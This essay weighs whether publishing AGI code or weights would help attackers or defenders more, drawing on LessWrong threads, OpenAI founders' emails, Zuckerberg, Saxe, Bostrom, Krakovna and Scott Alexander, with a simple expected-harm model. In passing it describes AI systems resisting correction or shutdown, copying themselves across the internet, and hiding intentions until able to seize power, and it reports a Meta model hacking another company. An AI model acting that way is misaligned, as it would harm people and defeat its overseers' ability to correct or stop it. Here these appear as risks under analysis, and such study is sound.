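# Would releasing AGI code publicly enable more misuse or more defence?

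## The argument that stolen code makes secrecy pointless

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. People disagree about whether to publish such a system for anyone to use, keep it inside the organisation that built it, or give it to chosen defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, before or instead of the public. Much of the disagreement concerns misuse, because an AGI that can find a flaw in a hospital's computers could help the hospital repair the flaw or help a criminal break in. One argument for publishing is that if thieves will take the code anyway, secrecy keeps it only from honest people.

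### The exchange of 2012

An early version of the argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI among other subjects. In August 2012 a user called lincolnquirk posted *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* there, shortly after the AI start-up Vicarious had raised $15 million from Good Ventures and Founders Fund. The user imagined that this investment would set off a wave of similar projects worth $450 million over ten years, enough to pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research with little incentive to make the result safe, and asked for ways to stop that.

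A user called Epiphany suggested that programmers could refuse to work on unsafe projects, campaigners could make such projects embarrassing to fund, and volunteers could build an open-source AGI before any company did. Epiphany's main argument for the open-source project was that a free AGI would fill the market and leave companies little to gain from rushing out a rival. Another user objected that a free AGI might well discourage firms that hoped to sell one, but would attract anyone who had a supercomputer and wanted to make money. Epiphany did not think an AGI would be safe merely because it was open.

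Epiphany brought up theft only to answer an expected objection, that bad people would write their own versions. Epiphany replied that pirates crack commercial software within days and that corporate spies would want to steal an AGI, so thieves might have the code "THE VERY NEXT DAY". In that case, Epiphany argued, the best protection against rogue AGIs would be for every open-source programmer to have an editable copy of a friendly one. On the forum, a "friendly" AI meant one whose goals are compatible with human welfare.

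Another user in the thread thought ordinary software was the wrong comparison. This user imagined a program, small enough for a floppy disk, that could turn any laptop into a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon. The user would not want to give everyone a copy just because thieves would get it anyway. Having a copy would not protect anyone from other people's bombs. An AGI might be similar, since people could perhaps turn it into a weapon cheaply and would find it much less useful for defence than for attack.

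Epiphany agreed about the scale of the power but drew the opposite conclusion. Epiphany argued that such power corrupts anyone who holds it alone, so everyone should hold it, including citizens and governments, every branch of government, and both law-abiding people and criminals. Each side would then check the other, as in mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither of two nuclear powers will strike first while each can destroy the other. Epiphany disliked this arrangement but thought it was better than the alternative.

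That answer changes the purpose of the defender's copy from protecting its holder, as in the original comment, to deterring an attacker. An AGI that finds and repairs flaws in its owner's computers is useful whoever the attacker is. Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker fears retaliation, and some of the people who can download a program will not fear it. Epiphany had made much the same point elsewhere under *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, when arguing against sabotaging AGI projects. Epiphany wrote that people who set out to build an AGI without much thought for safety are reckless, stupid or crazy, and that threats do not move them as they move others. That view is hard to reconcile with relying on mutual threats. The argument from theft seems stronger if it rests on protection, but it is then open to the floppy-disk objection, because a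 copy protects nobody if the technology mainly favours attack.

Two other remarks by Epiphany count against the proposal. Epiphany admitted that even a friendly AGI might not stay friendly, since someone could hack or fool it. An editable copy makes that easier, because the access that lets a programmer adapt the system for defence also lets an attacker remove whatever made it friendly. Epiphany also promised that the open-source group would test its AGI thoroughly before releasing it. Thorough tests presumably take longer than a day, so if thieves really need only a day, they will have the AGI before the group has finished testing it.

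### What there is to steal

Epiphany also doubted that an AGI would fit on a floppy disk. That depends on the part in question, because talk of stealing "the code" doesn't distinguish between source code, model weights and know-how.

Source code is the human-readable program that trains or runs an AI system. It is easy to copy and small enough for an employee to carry out of the building in a pocket. But it has limited use on its own, because a thief would still need either the model's weights or the computers to train a model from scratch, and few organisations can pay for enough computers to train a leading model.

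Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold most of the ability of systems built this way. They take up far more room than the program. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which is roughly 700,000 floppy disks but fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without paying for its training, and can train it further for other purposes. Developers sometimes publish weights. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download, run and alter its weights, whether or not its developer also publishes the training code and data.

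Know-how is what the staff have learned from experience, such as which methods failed, how to prepare the data, and how to keep a long training run from going wrong. Some of it is written down, but much of it is in people's heads. It spreads when someone changes employer or publishes a paper, usually in pieces and more slowly than a file, and a developer can't take it back from people who have left. It benefits only those who are ready to train their own model.

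A foreign government with large data centres might do a great deal with stolen source code, but a volunteer with a laptop could do very little with it. Publishing source code alone would therefore not give every open-source programmer the protection that Epiphany had in mind, because that protection requires weights and computers to run them on.

One proposal in the thread was to patent every conceivable AGI design and then refuse permission to build it. One drawback Epiphany listed was that a patent makes part of the design public, so a government or company that ignored patents could learn from it and gain an advantage. The same reasoning applies to publishing a finished AGI, which gives others much more than a design.

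### Four premises

With its missing step filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Thieves will take the code soon after it exists.
2. The thieves include people who will misuse it.
3. Other people are safer from that misuse if they hold a copy too.
4. Only public release can give them one.

The conclusion is that the developer should publish. Epiphany more or less stated the first three premises but did not state premise 4. Without it, the other three support only a weaker conclusion, that the people who need protection should have copies. A developer might achieve that by choosing those people and supplying them privately.

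"Soon" in premise 1 needs a definite length, because secrecy can give defenders a head start, meaning time during which they have a capability and attackers do not. A theft the day after completion would leave almost no head start, while a theft two years later would leave time to find and repair many flaws, if the developer used it for that. The comparison with piracy also supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because pirates start with a copy of a program that a company has already sold and only have to remove the copy protection. A thief who wants an unreleased AGI must first break into the developer's network or recruit someone who works there, so espionage is the closer comparison.

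Premise 2 is easy to accept in general, but the rest of the argument depends on who steals the code. An intelligence service that steals an AGI for its own use is a single, very capable opponent. A criminal gang has fewer computers and probably less patience. Giving programmers copies may help against the gang but do little against the intelligence service.

The floppy-disk reply attacks premise 3, which concerns the offence-defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. The balance may differ between kinds of attack. For example, defenders who learn of a flaw in a program can repair it, but knowing how to make a poison does not give them an antidote.

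Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that release does some good. Release also gives the AGI to people who would never have stolen it, and could not have, and some of them will misuse it. Whether the good outweighs that harm depends a lot on what kind of theft would have happened if the code had been kept secret.

### A leak and a theft

In a public release, the owner deliberately publishes the code or weights. In a public leak, someone puts them where anyone can copy them, without the owner's consent. Much the same people can get the files after a leak as after a release. In a private theft, one party takes the files and keeps them to itself, so only that party and the owner have them.

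Suppose a developer finishes an AGI in January and keeps it secret, but an employee posts the weights online in March. Everyone then has the AGI from March onwards. If the developer had published it in January, everyone would have had it two months earlier, and the situation after March would be nearly the same. Early release therefore mainly gives up those two months, when the developer could have tested the system, repaired flaws and warned the people most at risk. A leak after one day would make secrecy pointless, because the developer would gain only a day for this work, but it would make early release nearly pointless too, because defenders would get their copies almost as soon without it.

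Law-abiding organisations may refuse to use leaked files for fear of a lawsuit, which will not deter criminals. But the developer can deal with this on the day of the leak by giving everyone permission to use the files, so it does not have to publish them beforehand for this reason.

Now suppose that a single party steals the weights in March and tells no one. If the developer also keeps them secret, only the developer and the thief have copies, perhaps for years, and everyone else faces the thief without one. Releasing the weights in January would have given them to all of the thief's potential victims, but also to every other attacker in the world.

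A little algebra makes the trade plain. Let *q* be the probability that some party steals the AGI privately. Let *H* be the harm this party would do to people who have no copy, *h* the harm it would do to people who have one, and *k* the harm done by all the other attackers whom a release would equip. Secrecy then costs *qH* on average. Release costs *h* + *k*, whether or not anyone would have stolen anything. Release is the better choice only if

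*qH* > *h* + *k*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* = 100, *h* = 40 and *k* = 30. If theft is certain, the expected harm is 100 under secrecy and 70 under release, so the developer should publish. If the chance of theft is 60 per cent, the expected harm under secrecy falls to 60, and the developer should not publish. The two options are equal at 70 per cent, so with these numbers, showing that theft is more likely than not isn't enough to justify release.

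Premise 3 means that *h* is smaller than *H*. Even certain theft would not justify release if the floppy-disk objector is right that copies protect no one, or if copies do protect people but *k* is larger than the difference between *H* and *h*. None of the four premises limits *k*, which is probably the largest gap in the argument as Epiphany left it.

Premise 4 excludes another option, in which the developer equips only a chosen group of defenders. If they protected everyone equally well and none of them let the AGI out, the average harm would be *qh*. That is at most 40 in the example, and lower than under either secrecy or release whenever the probability of theft is above zero. The true figure would be higher, because real defenders would surely protect some people less well than others. But anyone who argues that the risk of theft justifies public release has to explain why this option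 fails.

Leaks and thefts also differ in how easily the developer can detect them. A leak is visible, so the developer can keep the AGI closed, watch for copies, and publish or license it once they appear. A private thief has reason to stay hidden, so a developer who waits for evidence of theft may not act until the damage is done. The argument for publishing in advance is strongest when a theft would be quick and private, because secrecy would gain little time and defenders would otherwise have no copy. But publishing in advance is risky because it can't be undone, whereas a developer who keeps the AGI closed can still publish it later.

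The number of private thieves also matters. If five governments and two criminal groups each secretly steal the AGI, *H* goes up because the victims face seven opponents. *K*, the harm from everyone else, goes down because the most capable attackers already have the system. In the extreme case where every serious attacker has a copy and no defender does, publication would mainly help the defenders. A thief may also sell the files or lose control of them, and once they reach the open internet, the case becomes a public leak.

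## The case for public release

Advocates of public release usually have reasons beyond the risk of theft. OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI widely when they started it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, when there was no AGI to steal. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk, later his co-chair at OpenAI, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought someone other than Google should do it first, and suggested a structure under which the technology would belong to the world.

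In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. At the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" left the founders room to hold something back, but it is missing from the version on OpenAI's website today.

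Musk explained the thinking the following year in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview by Altman (2016). He said no company or small group should control advanced AI, because the owner might misuse it or, even if well-meaning, might lose it to a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency. He called wide distribution the best available option and said he would welcome a better one.

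Some of OpenAI's founders did not intend it to publish a finished AGI. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk about an essay whose author feared that open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous, with a great deal of hardware, to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever said that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, and thought OpenAI need not share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing it over its change of course, so it had a reason to choose that passage. According to VentureBeat, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

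In his answer to Altman, Musk worries both about people who might steal the code and about those who would own it. Other advocates of release argue that defenders outnumber attackers. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### More defenders than attackers

Most people who would download an AGI don't want to hurt anyone, so some advocates expect defenders to gain more from it than attackers. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes this case for computer security in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more of the chips that run AI models. They also control the software and machines under attack, so they can search a program for flaws before they release it.

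Outnumbering attackers helps defenders only if they can combine their efforts. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use one hour of computing to search their own systems for flaws, and a criminal gang uses fifty. The hospitals use twenty times as much computing in total, but the gang can direct all fifty hours at a single hospital that has used one. The hospitals regain their advantage if they all run the same program and its maintainers fix, for everyone, any flaw that a hospital finds. The argument is therefore stronger for widely used software than for one hospital's badly configured network. Saxe wants defenders to use AI on such networks too, to fix exposed administrator pages, accounts without two-step login, and software with known flaws. Defenders have mostly lacked the labour to do this, and an AGI might supply it.

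Defenders' control of their software seems a more lasting advantage than their numbers. A company can check a program for flaws before selling it, and so before any attacker sees it, however many attackers there are. This does not help with programs already in use, which both sides can start searching for flaws on the day the AGI code is released.

Saxe also thinks attackers have less to gain than defenders do. He argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes, while defenders are losing and so have a strong motive to adopt new tools quickly. This may be true of skilled teams, but unskilled attackers don't yet have that ability and might gain more from an AGI than anyone. They would account for much of *k*, the harm done by attackers whom only a release would equip.

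Saxe points out that attackers have had AI tools for tricking people into giving up passwords for a few years without transforming their operations. He cites assessments by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which he reads as showing that AI has mostly improved existing methods of attack. This is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But Saxe was writing on 1 July 2026 about systems well short of an AGI, and the pattern may not hold for much stronger ones.

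Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, makes a similar argument about computing power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligence (an AI beyond human ability) for computer security, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to strengthen every system, and the world would be more secure than it is now. He expects defenders to have more computing power and so to get more out of the same model. As an early sign, he says that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, relied on widely available open models to patch flaws after a security incident. His July 2024 letter applied the point to governments, arguing that if everyone has similar models, institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. This argument is more reassuring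 about criminals than about hostile states, which may have as much computing power as the institutions meant to check them.

Zuckerberg argues differently about biological and chemical weapons, proposing controls on the physical production of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. He also says that harmful compounds have rarely caused serious trouble, although bad actors have been able to make them for decades, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Public release limits such adjustments, because a company can change a model that runs on its own computers but not weights that other people have already downloaded.

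The argument from numbers works even if nobody steals anything. It needs *k* to be small, and it needs premise 3, that people are safer with a copy, and premise 4, that only public release can equip the defenders. Saxe's own recommendations weaken premise 4. He wants companies to offer their most capable closed models widely while watching for abuse and responding to it quickly. He expects attackers to avoid those models because the companies would monitor and block them. Defenders could then use the models without the companies releasing the weights.

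Saxe wants more open-weight models from American companies for a different reason. He fears that if those companies abandon that market, computers across the democracies will run on models that China's government indirectly controls. He imagines such models doing 80 per cent of the AI work there and executing commands on important servers. He accepts that stronger American open-weight models would let attackers do more unobserved, but thinks this is the lesser danger. Because his argument depends on what Chinese developers publish, it would justify matching a Chinese open-weight model but gives much less reason to publish an American AGI with no Chinese equivalent.

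### Thieves will have it anyway

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024 makes the best-known modern version of the argument from theft. He argued that models that fit on a thumb drive are easy to steal, so if models were closed, America's adversaries would still have them but small firms would not. His argument, like the LessWrong comment of 2012, is that secrecy stops only honest people. But Zuckerberg had in mind a foreign state rather than software pirates, and he specified who would lack access.

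A small firm without the model cannot build products with it or use it to defend against a thief who has it. Only the second loss is part of the argument from theft, since the first would occur even if no thief existed.

Even if theft is certain, the case for release depends on *k*, and Zuckerberg offered a reason to think it is small. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as expecting AI development to stay so competitive that releasing any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". If so, an attacker who downloads the model gains little over what was already available. Defenders would also gain little, since they too could have used the next best model. The argument fails for the first AGI because, by definition, nothing comparable would exist yet.

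Meta also had a commercial reason to hold this view. It earns its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving away a model than a company that sells access to one would. Free models can also weaken such companies, which compete with Meta for researchers and users.

A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The press report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* treated this as a change of plan, because Meta had used openness to distinguish its Llama models from competitors' closed ones. The argument from theft doesn't support the change, since a more capable model is a more attractive target and its weights are no harder to copy. Zuckerberg's caution makes sense only if the harm from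 other people's copies grows with the model's ability, perhaps faster than the benefit, which is much the same claim his critics make.

In his essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg moved part of the way back towards open release, saying that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". On the same day, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models that *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described as designed to run on a laptop. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would also open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model, in the following weeks. Zuckerberg did not promise in the essay to publish Meta's most capable system, and he argued from the balance of power rather than from theft.

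He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He says this need not delay release much. The plan assumes that companies can keep the unfinished versions from adversaries for at least a few weeks or months, because the government would have no head start if thieves took every model as soon as it existed.

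### An owner whom nobody can check

Other advocates worry more about who already has an AGI than about who might steal it. A company or government with a secret AGI might use it against competitors, voters or its own customers, and outsiders might be unable to tell. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

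In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard applied a similar view to laws that would require a licence to develop AI models. Howard is a founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build such models. He argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or make matters worse, by concentrating power and perhaps undoing some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He saw a delicate balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself, and recommended openness and broad consultation. Howard was writing about government restrictions, but a developer's own choice to keep its weights private can have much the same result, since either may leave a few organisations with models that nobody else can examine.

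Adding the owner to the algebra changes the conditions for release. Let *M* be the harm that an owner would do as the only holder of the AGI and that public copies would prevent. Secrecy then costs *qH* + *M*, and release is the better choice if

*qH* + *M* > *h* + *k*.

With the invented numbers used earlier (*H* = 100, *h* = 40 and *k* = 30), release was better only if the chance of theft was above 70 per cent. If *M* is 20, the chance only has to be above 50 per cent. If *M* is more than 70, release is better even if nobody would steal the AGI. The argument from concentrated power is therefore the most independent of the three, because premises 1 and 2 can both be false without affecting it.

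But *M* includes only the harm that copies would prevent, and copies may not prevent much. An owner with the largest data centres can run more instances of the same AGI than anyone else, and can use them to build a better one. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and could then have more power than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He argues that Meta and others must therefore build enough computing capacity and devote most of it to people's own goals. Even if this works, it depends on data centres, and a volunteer with a downloaded copy would contribute little.

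Zuckerberg also uses "everyone has it" to describe access that does not require published weights. Much of the essay is about personal agents that Meta would provide, with free versions for billions of people. Users would depend on Meta to keep providing them. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Selling access to those models would at least partly avoid this without a public release. Other checks on the owner might also help. Meta, for example, says it will give its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Advocates of publishing weights therefore also need to show that directors, regulators, courts and paying customers would not restrain the owner well enough.

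Meta is an odd advocate for dispersing power, given its own size. PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", the business that brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Yet Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but still said that open-source AI was vital for defending against control by oligarchs.

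Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, made a more unusual argument in *Transparent AGI* (2016). He accepted that keeping a particular AGI with a chosen group might be safer than spreading it, depending on how good the group was, how many malicious or irresponsible people there were, how much computing power the AGI needed, and whether everyone else would start a fight over being excluded. But he thought that comparing two ways of handling the same AGI ignored how openness would affect the kind of AGI people built.

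Goertzel argued that an open project would attract more varied contributors, whose thinking would not be narrowed by commercial goals. If a small expert group thought it could do better, it could copy the code and develop its own version. He therefore expected open development to produce a more robust and beneficial AGI. He granted that a malicious group could more easily get hold of an open AGI, but weighed this against the chance that a closed one would go wrong in the hands of well-meaning people or, more probably, people with narrow commercial or military aims. He thought neither side had a decisive argument. He also had an interest in promoting openness, since OpenCog needed the contributors and goodwill he was asking people to give to open projects.

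Goertzel's most important concession is that there is a reasonable argument for secrecy if the first AGI depends on a fairly small and simple trick that puts anyone who knows it far ahead, and if one trusts the people who hold the secret. He expected the first AGI to be more complicated, with many different software components that would take years to combine. He thought such a project would leak anyway, because staff at big companies change jobs and spies would probably get into a government laboratory.

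Today's models fit neither description well. Departing staff take know-how with them, as Goertzel predicted, but a thief who copies the weights needs neither that know-how nor a large community of contributors. This makes the models closer to the simple trick, so his concession probably applies more widely than he expected.

His main argument also requires openness during development. If a company trains an AGI in secret and publishes the weights afterwards, outside contributors can't help while it makes the important choices. They can still test the finished system, but by then anyone who wants to misuse it can also get a copy.

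### The open letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, combines several of these arguments. The signatories ask American policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. Much of the letter is about prices, competition and customers' freedom to change suppliers. On security, the signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They add that outsiders may be unable to see when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. The chip maker Nvidia made a stronger claim in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), arguing that defenders respond more slowly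 if they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own computers.

The number of signatories grew quickly. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the original 25, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face, IBM, Palantir and the French developer Mistral. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reported 235 signatories on 2 August and described OpenAI as a later signer. Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August, including Google and Amazon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had not signed, and it published its own position three days after the letter's date.

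Many signatories stand to gain from open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that people run them on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Hugging Face distributes the models, and the security company CrowdStrike sells protection against attackers who use AI. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want those models to be cheap. The letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which helps smaller developers catch up with larger ones. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, but signing required little of them because the letter does not commit any signatory to publish anything. The letter also does not mention AGI. A company can oppose a ban on today's open-weight models and refuse to publish a far more capable one without contradicting itself.

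The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, which they say has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Zuckerberg draws the same lesson in his essay, saying that more people find the flaws in open systems and that users can easily upgrade to safer versions. The comparison holds for a hospital that wants its open-weight model to be reliable, since the hospital will install improved versions. But an attacker who has removed the safeguards from an old version has no reason to replace it. The signatories accept that developers can't control released weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

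## The case for keeping the code closed

People who argue against publishing AGI code worry most about how many people would have it. While only one organisation has the code, its staff decide when to run the system, for what purpose and with what precautions. After publication, everyone with a copy makes these decisions separately, and other people bear the consequences of the worst ones.

### Whoever launches first

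Two LessWrong users argued about releasing AGI code in a December 2010 thread under the post *Best career models for doing research?*. The critic of release pointed out that people who can inspect an AGI's code for errors can also launch it. If a project publishes when it is nearly ready, many people will each judge whether the safety measures are good enough, and some will change the AGI's goals to suit themselves before launching it. The critic concluded that "the hastiest party's AGI wins".

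Some invented numbers show how quickly this risk grows. Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance of launching its AGI recklessly, while each of a thousand other people would have only a 0.1 per cent chance. If all thousand get a copy and decide independently, the chance that at least one launches it recklessly is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. So *k* should include the harm caused by careless holders as well as by attackers.

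The other user thought that shared code would keep power evenly spread, because no organisation could keep a large lead. This user said that in ordinary software, the worst abuses had come from companies that kept their code secret. If the owners of an open project behave badly, other programmers can fork it, copying the code and developing their own version. The developers of LibreOffice, a free office suite, had recently done this because they feared that Oracle would exploit their users.

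The critic replied that organisations inclined to abuse their users rarely publish their code. The critic added that forking gives people good software of their own but does not stop anyone else from running software that harms them. LibreOffice's users only needed a word processor they could trust, and Oracle's version could not attack them.

The defender of openness answered that good software is itself a protection, because people with an AGI can anticipate attacks and prepare for them, while people who face a secret program on someone else's server cannot. This answer is fair if a criminal is looking for flaws in a hospital's network, since the hospital's copy may find them first. It is much weaker if a careless owner has launched an AGI that is already improving itself on more computers than the hospital will ever have.

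The critic thought openness would guard against domination by a bad organisation only under four conditions, and gave each a probability:

- no AGI improves itself so fast that it leaves the others behind (0.4);
- everyone has to share their code, so no bad organisation can add secret improvements to the public version (0.2);
- competing AIs keep a stable balance of power at every stage of their development (0.05);
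- nobody can make an AI more powerful by taking less care to keep its goals stable (0.5).

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since AIs that improve slowly seem more likely to stay in balance. But the combined chance can't be greater than that of the least likely condition, which is 5 per cent on these estimates.

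The other user disagreed with most of this analysis but challenged only one figure, the 0.2 chance that everyone shares their code. That figure implies a 0.8 chance that someone keeps code secret, which the user thought was too low. Raising it would make the critic's overall estimate even smaller. The objection helps the case for openness only if universal sharing isn't necessary, and perhaps it isn't, because people with the public version may resist a secretive organisation better than people with nothing. Without the requirement that everyone share, the estimate rises to 1 per cent. Also changing the chance of a stable balance from 0.05 to 0.5 would raise it to 10 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about how AIs would behave towards one another, which nobody could check in 2010.

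The critic would have preferred to let trustworthy people study the code somewhere they could not take it away. Even that seemed risky, because a project that reveals it has an AGI attracts spies.

### Dr Good and Dr Amoral

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander turned the worry about haste into an argument about races. An interviewer had asked OpenAI's founders whether they would be arming "Dr. Evil", and Altman had answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong person. He wrote that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, that would already be more than we have a right to expect.

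Alexander imagined a race between Dr Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they are otherwise evenly matched, Dr Amoral will win because he skips the tests. Dr Good's best hope is that the top researchers see the danger and join him, putting him far enough ahead to have time for testing. But if he publishes his work before he has finished testing, Dr Amoral can download it and run it at once. Alexander argued that openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon an AI is run.

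Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. The second is that people will find powerful AIs hard to control. Google can correct its map program when it sends drivers towards a cliff, but a superhuman AI with a bad goal might resist correction. He granted that if AI instead advanced slowly and stayed easy to control, openness would prevent anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

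He did not think this benefit justified the risk. He argued that governments break up monopolies, and that even a company that secretly took over the world would be a lesser evil than human extinction. He thought *k* could be so large that *M*, the harm done by an unchecked owner, hardly mattered. But he relied on governments to notice a dangerous owner in time, which they might not do if progress were fast. He replied that if progress were fast, Dr Evil would be a real danger too, so nobody should give him the research. That is a good reason to keep the code from Dr Evil, but it does not help if he already owns it.

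Sutskever discussed Alexander's essay in his email of January 2016. According to a court document reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had sent the essay to Musk that morning and warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". As a competitor, Hassabis had reasons to discourage OpenAI, but Sutskever did not dispute the logic. He treated the danger as real if both AI advances in a sudden leap and safe AI takes more work to build than dangerous AI.

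OpenAI's founders had considered limits on what they would release before Alexander wrote. In November 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

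### A leader that cannot pause

A developer that plans to be open at first and closed later can get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later danger. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if a developer can change its mind, outsiders cannot rely on it to share an AGI, and the hope that it would share was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

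Bostrom expected openness, by which he mostly meant the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, to make the race to build advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a method of control after the rest of its AI is working. It can take that time if it is two years ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, stopping would put it behind. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that will go on without safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe AI is, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the lower speed.

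Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would keep them all in check, because if developers all start from the same published design, their AIs may share the same flaw. He also worried that some technologies might favour attack however many defenders there were. His example was an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to guard against. The more people who can make it, the more likely one of them is to release it, perhaps by accident.

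Bostrom acknowledged that openness has several benefits. It would spread useful technology sooner and make a small group less likely to monopolise AI. Outside researchers might also help more with safety than with performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities. And developers have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins the race. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, even though he saw dangers in publishing the code. He called his conclusions tentative.

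*Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna's response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, argued that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, especially before thorough testing. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, and people might be unable to shut it down or stop it copying itself across the internet. But Krakovna also thought complete secrecy was a bad idea. She suggested publishing the part of the program that specifies the AGI's goals and withholding the part that pursues them. With current models, this would reveal less than she hoped, because much of a model's behaviour depends on its weights.

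The weakness in Bostrom's argument is that a secret lead only gives a developer the chance to pause. The developer may use the time to make its AI more powerful, or its lead may be small. Alexander had heard by 2015 that competition was so intense that a careful team might not keep up. If several rivals are a few weeks behind, the leader loses only those weeks by publishing its code, although publication may also bring dozens of competitors who were years behind into the race.

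### Alexander changes his mind

In August 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in *Open Questions On Open Weights* and described himself as neutral about open-weight models. He said he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they did not yet know how much training and computing power advanced AI would need. They had pictured algorithms that could leak and let anyone with a copy become a leading laboratory. He now thinks people who download an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it. On that view, Dr Amoral would need large data centres as well as the files.

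Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. He argues that if open-weight models become dangerous while the closed ones are under control, people will have had six months to prepare using the closed ones. But this gap exists because the leading companies don't release their weights. If the developer of the first AGI released it as soon as it was finished, defenders would have no such head start. His revision is therefore more reassuring about open models that trail the leaders than about the release of an AGI ahead of all other models.

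He thinks open weights will probably be unsustainable in the long run, but he would let governments wait for a "first foreshock" before restricting them because, he argues, people resent paying to prevent a disaster they have not seen and overreact once it begins. He expects criminals who use AI for hacking to do visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and governments to act long before the internet collapses. In the meantime, people can still own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He makes an exception for the risk that an AI itself seizes power, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

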